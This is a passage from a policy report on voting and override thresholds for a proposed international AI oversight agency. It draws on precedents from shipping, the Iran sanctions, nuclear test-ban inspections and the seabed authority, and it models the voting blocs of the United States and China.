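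China's conduct is harder to interpret, but it may be better evidence about the default rule. China supported the framework in a vote early in the October meeting, then appeared to favour explicit acceptance the next day, according to Lloyd's List. It later voted for the adjournment. China may therefore have accepted the policy but disliked the default, or it may have wanted a polite way to delay the framework.

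In 2026 the opponents used the delay to weaken the proposal. In May the US State Department claimed credit for forcing members to consider alternatives (Pigott, 2026, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*). By early December, China again backed the framework, but oil-producing countries still opposed it. The IMO's environment committee approved a compromise text as a basis for further talks (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*). Under that text, companies could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and the measures would start in 2029 at the earliest.

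On 4 December, IMO members postponed adoption for a second time, and talks will continue in 2027, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Members also don't seem to have settled which acceptance procedure to use.

### Sanctions that a veto couldn't stop

In 2015 China voted for a default rule under which it could not use its Security Council veto to stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning. Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions as part of a nuclear deal. If a government in the deal complained that Iran had seriously failed to keep its promises, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back.

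France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, but nine votes were needed. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

China and Russia called the return of UN sanctions on Iran invalid. They argued that the three European countries had skipped steps in the nuclear deal's dispute procedure and had broken commitments themselves. In October, both joined Iran in telling the UN that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired. As the main buyer of Iranian oil, China had an obvious interest in opposing the sanctions. But its legal objection was that nobody had properly triggered the default rule, and it didn't deny that it had agreed to be bound by that rule.

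The United States had tried to trigger the same rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members rejected the attempt, mostly arguing that a country outside the deal had no right to complain under it. Most governments carried on as before. In 2025 the objectors were in the minority, and the EU reimposed its own sanctions within days.

A default rule is therefore easier to dispute when the treaty doesn't settle who can trigger it and who checks that the conditions are met. This is a reason to make an AI agency's emergency orders depend on listed events and endorsement by independent experts. A government could still call such an order invalid, but it would have to reject a detailed procedure it had agreed to.

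### Starting and continuing a nuclear inspection

China's clearest objection to a default rule came during the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996. Negotiators had to decide how inspectors would get permission to look for evidence of a secret explosion. The United States favoured a "red light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's council voted to stop it. China insisted on a "green light" rule, under which the council would have to vote to approve an inspection, and initially wanted a two-thirds majority.

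The chairman's draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required 26 votes, a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, to approve an on-site inspection. China got this raised to 30, and both China and the United States signed the treaty in September 1996. Neither has ratified it, and it hasn't entered into force, so nobody has used the rule.

China insisted on an affirmative vote to start an inspection because it feared that other countries would use inspections for spying or harassment. It was willing to sign the ban on nuclear tests, so the demand wasn't simply a way of opposing the treaty, though a country that might want to hide something would ask for the same protection. China did accept that an inspection, once started, could continue by default. Under Article IV, inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and they can then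 continue unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop them.

Three years earlier, China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a challenge inspection start unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The difference may reflect how much each inspection could expose, since nuclear test sites are among a country's most closely guarded places. Frontier data centres could seem just as sensitive to Beijing, especially if its armed forces use them. If so, China might want a vote before inspectors enter a site for the first time but accept follow-up visits by default. However, the evidence is 30 years old, and China now has much more technology to protect.

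### Where the two governments stand on AI

The current American objection to an AI agency extends beyond its voting rule. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI. In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he also said the United States would not allow such regulation.

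No override threshold could satisfy a government that doesn't want the agency at all. The shipping case suggests that even if the United States changed its mind about the agency, it would closely scrutinize anything that raised money or imposed large costs without its active consent.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that autumn. Chinese officials talk mostly about shared standards, help for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty. A body with those aims could work entirely by consensus, so China's support for one is weak evidence that China would accept an agency able to publish adverse findings or pause training over Chinese objections.

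The two countries have made more progress with each other, through the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September. Before the leaders met again on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. That is the closest either government has come to the agency's first kind of decision, though they would be comparing methods without accepting each other's results.

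After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Rediff (2026) reported. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA. Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is broader and vaguer.

China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened controls on technology exports days before, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

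VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both judgements look sound for now. Each government can refuse anything in two-way talks, so the dialogue hasn't shown whether either would accept a decision made by a vote it could lose.

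The US position, at least, can change with the administration. One administration made the default in the health regulations take effect sooner, and the next used that default to opt out. A treaty would need to survive such changes in both directions.

### Getting round a default rule without winning the vote

Governments can defeat a default rule by blocking a proposal before it reaches the stage at which silence counts as consent. In shipping, a simple majority did this by postponing the meeting before the tacit acceptance period could start. An AI treaty could prevent this by starting the objection period on the day the secretariat sends out its evidence and barring motions to suspend it. Opponents would then need enough votes to override the default.

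A government could also obstruct an AI agency by blocking appointments. It could block the choice of a director-general or of the experts on call as easily as that of the legal panel. Letting people serve until they are replaced solves only part of the problem, because people can resign or die in office. The treaty should name a fallback, such as a choice by lot from a list that members have already approved.

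Withholding money can have the same effect more quietly. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until members agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body to a small fraction of its earlier level. A secretariat that has to run expensive tests would be more vulnerable to this kind of pressure than a court. Members could pay several years' contributions in advance, and the treaty could keep the testing budget separate so that no member could use a dispute over one finding to cut it. Neither measure would help for long if the largest contributor stopped paying.

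Refusing to recognise a decision works best for a country with powerful supporters. China and Russia couldn't stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but UN sanctions committees decide by consensus, so both countries can still obstruct enforcement. A default rule for the main decision is therefore not enough if later steps still need everyone's agreement. An order to pause training could take effect on time but achieve little if the council then had to agree unanimously on who would check the data centre.

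A government can also pressure others to object. The United States could offer or withhold advanced chips to win votes against an act, and China could do the same with rare earths. A secret ballot would weaken such pressure but also let governments overturn a finding without defending their choice in public.

Withdrawal is the hardest to prevent. The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after announcing its decision. According to Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*, leaving freed it from the organisation's constraints. It has stayed in the IMO, where it has so far been able to get its way as a member.

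An AI treaty could require a year's notice before withdrawal and keep existing restrictions in force during that time. This would give the other members time to negotiate and prepare. But duties that outlast membership can also push a government to act sooner, as the health amendments did when they would have bound a country that was already leaving. A notice period also wouldn't make the United States or China obey an order that either considered a serious threat to its security.

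## Override thresholds that neither country could use alone

A government that can overturn a bad decision by winning a vote has less reason to leave an agency or withhold its funding. But if the government can overturn decisions alone, the agency can never act against its wishes.

Neither the United States nor China should be able to overturn an act alone, or to keep one in force when every other member wants it gone. The support of its usual allies should not be enough either, because that would give it the same power in practice. Negative consensus is therefore unsuitable, because it would let either country alone keep a false finding against the other in force.

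Pauwelyn (2026), in *A framework for WTO reform*, argues that trade rules required more control by members as the rules became more binding and left governments fewer ways out. By that reasoning, the threshold for overriding a published test result can be high, because governments remain free to ignore the result, but the threshold for overriding a finding of breach must be low enough that the accused state has a real chance of meeting it.

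### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two draft treaties have very different councils. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book's website, has a council of 15 in which no member has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, and the treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with two seats, one for the United States and one for China.

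| | Website draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The council's own decisions | A majority, or two-thirds for a few | Both countries must agree |
| Proposals from the technical staff | Need the council's approval | Stand unless one country vetoes them |
| Choosing the director-general | Two-thirds | Both countries must agree |
| Who pays | All members, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members only |

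The veto in the right-hand column amounts to default adoption with an override threshold of one, meaning a single objection can block a decision. The website draft mostly uses affirmative adoption, except for urgent changes to compute thresholds, which last thirty days. The council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes on whether to extend one of these changes.

Under the website draft, neither country could block a decision alone. But the council needs ten members for a quorum, so six could stay away, prevent the vote and let an urgent change lapse. Counting absent members towards the quorum once they have had proper notice would prevent this.

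Scher and colleagues have strong reasons for preferring the veto. They write that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", because the United States and China lead frontier AI and no agreement can work without both. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries together could bring in nearly everyone else. A rule that lets other members outvote the United States or China could drive out a member the agency can't replace.

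They also value speed. The agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments must approve a change, and the technical staff can act quickly if only two governments can stop them. Each country would also give up little independence, because both would continue to gather their own intelligence and check each other's compliance, which matters when neither trusts the other.

The veto does less harm in this treaty than it would in most, because the treaty starts with a strict ban. If China vetoes an exemption for a large American medical model, the ban on large training runs remains. Deadlock is therefore usually the more cautious outcome, although better algorithms would gradually allow more capable models under the same limit. In an agency that began with only testing and reporting, deadlock would leave the world's largest training runs almost unrestricted.

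The veto also becomes more obstructive as the council grows. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join, and each would get a veto. If each member independently vetoed one staff decision in ten, 81% of decisions (0.9²) would survive with two members, 59% with five, and 21% with 15.

The case for the veto is strongest for acts that heavily burden one of the two powers. It is weaker for a test result, which doesn't require anyone to do anything. Even for such acts, each country mainly needs to know that its rival's allies can't easily outvote it, and an override threshold well above one country can provide that assurance.

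### Five American votes, four Chinese and six uncommitted

To compare thresholds, suppose the United States can count on four allies in a council of 15, and China on three. The American bloc then has five votes, the Chinese bloc has four, and six members are uncommitted.

If overturning an act takes five votes or fewer, the American bloc can do it alone. If it takes 11 or more, the bloc can keep any act in force by itself, because the other ten members don't have enough votes to overturn it. Only thresholds from six to ten avoid both problems.

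To see how easily a bloc could win the extra votes it needs, assume that the rival bloc opposes the override and that each uncommitted member supports it with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that exactly x of the six support it is

P(X = x) = C(6, x) / 64

where C(6, x) is the number of ways to choose x members out of six. With a threshold of eight, the American bloc needs at least three of the six, so its chance is (20 + 15 + 6 + 1) / 64, or about 66%.

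| Votes needed | The American bloc needs | Its chance | The Chinese bloc needs | Its chance | Both blocs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 66% | 4 of 6 | 34% | Have enough |
| 9 | 4 of 6 | 34% | 5 of 6 | 11% | Have exactly enough |
| 10 | 5 of 6 | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2% | One vote short |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten makes an easy win much less likely for either side, but it increases the American bloc's relative advantage. The American bloc is about twice as likely to succeed as the Chinese bloc at eight votes, and seven times as likely at ten. One extra ally matters more when the threshold is high, so the two governments would probably fight hard over who gets the seats.

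Many uncommitted members would stay silent, which makes overrides even harder. If each uncommitted member had a 25% chance of supporting an override, the American bloc would have a 17% chance of success if eight votes were required and about a 0.5% chance if ten were required.

The uncommitted members might also vote together, for example if one power threatened to cut off their chip supply. If all six voted the same way, with even odds either way, each bloc would succeed half the time at either threshold. A threshold of ten therefore protects an act from a bloc that wins over a few members one by one, but not from a bloc that wins over all six.

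A high threshold also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the secretariat makes a serious error that hurts China, and each uncommitted member is 90% likely to vote to correct it. If the American bloc still opposes the override, the Chinese bloc succeeds 98% of the time with a threshold of eight votes but only 53% of the time with a threshold of ten. If the error hurts the United States and the Chinese bloc opposes correcting it, the American bloc succeeds 89% of the time with a threshold of ten. The threshold should therefore be lower for acts that would do great harm if they were wrong.

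### The seabed rule

States have already written a default rule partly to win over the United States. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. That year, an American delegation complained that the Authority didn't give a proportionate voice to the countries most affected by its decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed the rules and was meant to make participation universal.

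Under section 3 of the agreement's annex, a commission of experts examines each application to explore or mine the seabed. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member council must approve the application unless it votes to reject it. Rejection takes two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of four groups called chambers. If the council makes no decision, the application counts as approved, normally after 60 days. If the experts recommend rejection or make no recommendation, the application needs an ordinary vote in its favour.

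Three of the four chambers, which represent large consumers of the minerals, investors in seabed mining, and exporters, have only four members each. The developing countries on the council form the fourth chamber. Two members of a four-seat chamber can stop the council from overturning an approval, because the other two are not a majority. In theory, an application could therefore be approved even if the council voted 34 to 2 against it.

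Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, explains that the changes to the consumers' chamber were meant to accommodate the United States and Russia. One seat goes to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, if that state wants it. This guarantees the United States a seat even if another economy overtakes it, which Wolfrum compares to permanent membership of the Security Council. With one ally in the chamber, the United States could have blocked an override of any approval that the experts recommended.

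The United States still didn't join. President Clinton sent the agreement to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needs. Opponents mainly objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue, and no override threshold could resolve that objection. An AI treaty would need the same Senate majority, so a rule that satisfies a president might not be enough.

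The seabed rule also protects permissions, whereas most of an AI agency's default acts would publish bad news or restrict somebody. The United States wanted mining approvals to be hard to reject, partly because its own companies might apply for them. It might not want restrictions on those companies to be equally hard to overturn. The closest match in AI is the website draft's default approval of reported training runs. The agency's staff can extend their own deadline for those decisions without limit, though governments can appeal, whereas only the council can extend the deadline under the seabed agreement.

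An AI agency could copy the experts' role more easily. Wolfrum says the commission must judge applications on financial, technical and legal grounds, not on politics or general policy. He also warns that its composition is crucial, because its recommendation largely determines the council's decision. The same would be true of an AI agency's legal panel and on-call experts, so the treaty should set their qualifications and terms of office.

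### How much room a threshold gives the secretariat

Lawyers and economists call rules of this kind reverse majority voting. *Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) compares the WTO's dispute system with two EU procedures, one for anti-dumping duties on unfairly cheap imports and one under the Fiscal Compact, which limits government deficits. Rejecting a WTO report requires all member governments to agree, while rejection takes a qualified majority in the EU's fiscal procedure and took a simple majority in its anti-dumping procedure.

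The voting threshold affects what officials propose as well as what survives a vote. *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union* (Crombez and Vangerven, 2014) presents a model in which the European Commission and member states know each other's preferences. The Commission proposes the duty it likes best among those that a simple majority of governments prefer to no change, which need not be the duty the typical government would like best.

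An AI secretariat could use a default rule in the same way. Suppose it wants to cut a compute threshold as far as it can. The least tolerant of the 15 council members would accept a cut by a factor of up to 1.2, the next up to 1.4, and so on to 4.0 for the most tolerant. If everybody votes, an override threshold of eight lets the secretariat cut by a factor of 2.6, because only seven members object. A threshold of ten allows a factor of 3.0, and negative consensus allows 4.0, even though 14 members would oppose it.

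This is why the limits on what the secretariat may do by default matter as much as the number of votes needed to stop it. If the treaty caps default cuts at the efficiency gain the secretariat has measured, raising the threshold from eight votes to ten can't lead to a cut larger than that gain.

Seikel (2016) argues that the switch to a reversed qualified majority in the EU's deficit rules looked merely technical but changed the balance between the Commission and the member states. EU legislators introduced the method through legislation, and it isn't obvious that the EU's treaties allow it, a question that *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines. An AI agency could avoid that dispute by putting each override threshold in the treaty that members ratify.

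### Weighted votes and chambers

Giving the United States and China more votes than other members can easily let one of them save an act from being overturned, though it may seem fairer to the countries with the most at stake. Suppose members hold 100 votes in proportion to their computing power, and the United States has 50. If overturning an act takes 60 votes, the other members can't do it without the United States. Any member has this power if it holds more votes than the total minus the override threshold, which is 40 here.

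The International Fund for Agricultural Development is a more balanced model. As Wolfrum described it in 1995, its 1,800 votes were split equally between developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. Suppose an AI council gave 600 votes to an American group, 600 to a Chinese group and 100 to each of six uncommitted members, and set the override threshold at 1,100. Each power's group would then need five of the six uncommitted members. Under the earlier assumptions, each would have an 11% chance of reaching the threshold, instead of 11% for one and 2% for the other. The two groups could also overturn an act together, since they would have 1,200 votes between them.

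This arrangement is in theory the fairest between the two powers, but it would require governments to declare themselves members of an American or a Chinese camp, which many are trying to avoid. It would also be hard to change if a country switched sides. Giving each member one vote leaves the blocs informal and lets allies disagree with the power that leads their bloc.

A different problem arises if overturning an act requires a majority in a chamber of leading AI countries. If only the United States and China sat in that chamber, either could keep any act in force by refusing to vote against it. In a chamber of four, each would need just one partner. The seabed agreement allows this because the aim there is to make approvals hard to overturn. An AI agency also has to correct its own mistakes, so it shouldn't use small chambers for overrides.

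### A right to delay

An objection that only delayed a decision would give a government time to negotiate. Wolfrum distinguishes two procedures that diplomats call consensus. A formal objection defeats a proposal under the first, but under the second it only postpones the decision, which members can later make by majority vote. The seabed agreement's council uses the second procedure for most questions, and the council can put off a vote when members still have a chance of agreeing.

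An AI agency could allow a change to compute thresholds to be delayed once, for thirty days. Algorithms usually improve little in that time, so a chance to settle a dispute is worth the delay. The government asking for the delay should have to state its objection and meet the secretariat and any interested members within two weeks.

The treaty should allow only one delay for each act, however many governments want one. Otherwise, all 15 members could delay an act for thirty days in turn, postponing it for 450 days. Because each act could be delayed only once, the treaty would not need to reserve the right for the United States and China. A smaller country could use it too, perhaps when it needed time to find an expert.

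A member could still routinely delay every decision, so each should have a limited number of objections a year. Members should not be able to delay emergency orders, because even a few days could defeat their purpose. An incident classification could allow only the 24-hour publication delay already proposed for the most serious cross-border incidents.

### Letting the two powers overturn an act together

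With an override threshold of ten, the American and Chinese blocs together would be one vote short. Under the coin-flip assumption, this would rarely matter, because at least one of the six uncommitted members would join them in 63 cases out of 64. But their allies could vote differently from Washington and Beijing. If all of them supported an act that both governments rejected, the two governments would have only their own votes and would need eight more.

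A joint override would let the two governments block any of the agency's acts, provided that both filed written objections within the time limit. Suppose each government dislikes 40% of acts, independently of the other. If each had a veto, they would block 1 − 0.6² = 64% of acts, compared with 0.4² = 16% under a joint override.

In practice, the opinions of the United States and China wouldn't be independent. Both have large AI industries, so both may dislike a strict compute limit or a long pause. A joint override would then be most useful to them against the most important restrictions. It would protect neither country from an act that the other supported, so each would have to rely on the ordinary threshold in that case.

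The other 13 members could fairly complain that two powers would rule the rest. Developing countries have made similar complaints for decades. Wolfrum describes their objections to privileging small groups of states in international organisations, and cites a UN charter that calls for all states to take part equally in decisions. Developing countries later accepted voting by groups in some organisations, but with safeguards to stop the other groups from overruling any one group.

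A joint override would be a privilege for the two governments, because another pair, such as France and India, would have no such power. It could also leave other countries exposed to a danger that the secretariat had tried to stop. But the two governments could use it only to remove an act, not to impose one. The other 13 could also overturn an act with ten votes, even if both governments wanted to keep it. This is much less privilege than in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where either country can veto a staff decision alone.

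The practical argument for a joint override is that the agency couldn't enforce a restriction that both countries refused to apply to their own companies. A formal override would at least make them give their reasons in public. Even after an override, the secretariat could publish its evidence, and other governments could adopt the restriction at home.

The joint override should apply only to changes in compute thresholds and to emergency orders, because the argument for it doesn't extend to findings. A test result is useful even if both governments dislike it, and nobody has to enforce it. A joint override of compliance findings would be even worse, because the US could agree to cancel a finding against China in return for the same favour later.

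### Thresholds for the five kinds of act

The next table gives a possible rule, in a council of 15, for each act found suitable for default adoption earlier in this report. It leaves out large threshold changes, disputed breaches and penalties, which would all need a vote in favour.

| Act | Time limit | Votes needed to overturn it | Expiry | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation finding | 21 days for comments, or 3 if a release is imminent | 10, only to send it back once for a fault of method | None, but the secretariat must correct errors | It creates no duties, and dissents appear beside it |
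| Small cut to a compute threshold | 60 days for objections, one possible delay of 30 days, then 30 days' notice | 10, or the United States and China together | None within the agreed band, 30 days for an emergency cut below it | Without small cuts, the limit loosens as algorithms improve |
| Incident classification | 48 hours for comments, with a provisional level within 72 hours | 10, with written reasons, to change the level | None, with reviews after 14 and 90 days | A late warning loses much of its value |
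| Listed breach confirmed by the legal panel | 60 days after the panel's opinion | 8 of the 14 members other than the accused | None, but the panel can reopen the case | A false accusation can do lasting harm |
| Emergency order | Immediate effect, with a council meeting by the seventh day | 10, or the United States and China together | 30 days, unless 8 members vote to renew it, with a limit of 90 days | Waiting for a vote could make the order useless |

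The breach finding has the lowest override threshold because mistakes about it are the most dangerous. A two-thirds rule would require ten of the 14 remaining members to overturn a finding. If China were the accused, its three allies and all six uncommitted members would have only nine votes, so a false finding could stand even if every uncommitted member saw the error.

With an override threshold of eight votes, China's allies would need five of the six uncommitted members to overturn a finding against China, and American allies would need four to overturn one against the United States. If each uncommitted member were 90% likely to recognise a mistaken finding, China's allies would succeed 89% of the time and American allies 98%. If the uncommitted members voted at random, those chances would be 11% and 34%, so neither country could count on escaping a sound finding.

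Emergency orders keep the higher override threshold of ten because they expire. If the council doesn't override a mistaken order at its first meeting, the order still needs eight supporters to be renewed.

These numbers depend on the size of the blocs. If the United States could rely on five allies instead of four, its six votes could save any act from being overridden at a threshold of ten, and the threshold would have to fall to nine. Negotiators should therefore agree on who gets the seats before setting the thresholds, and recalculate the thresholds whenever the council grows.
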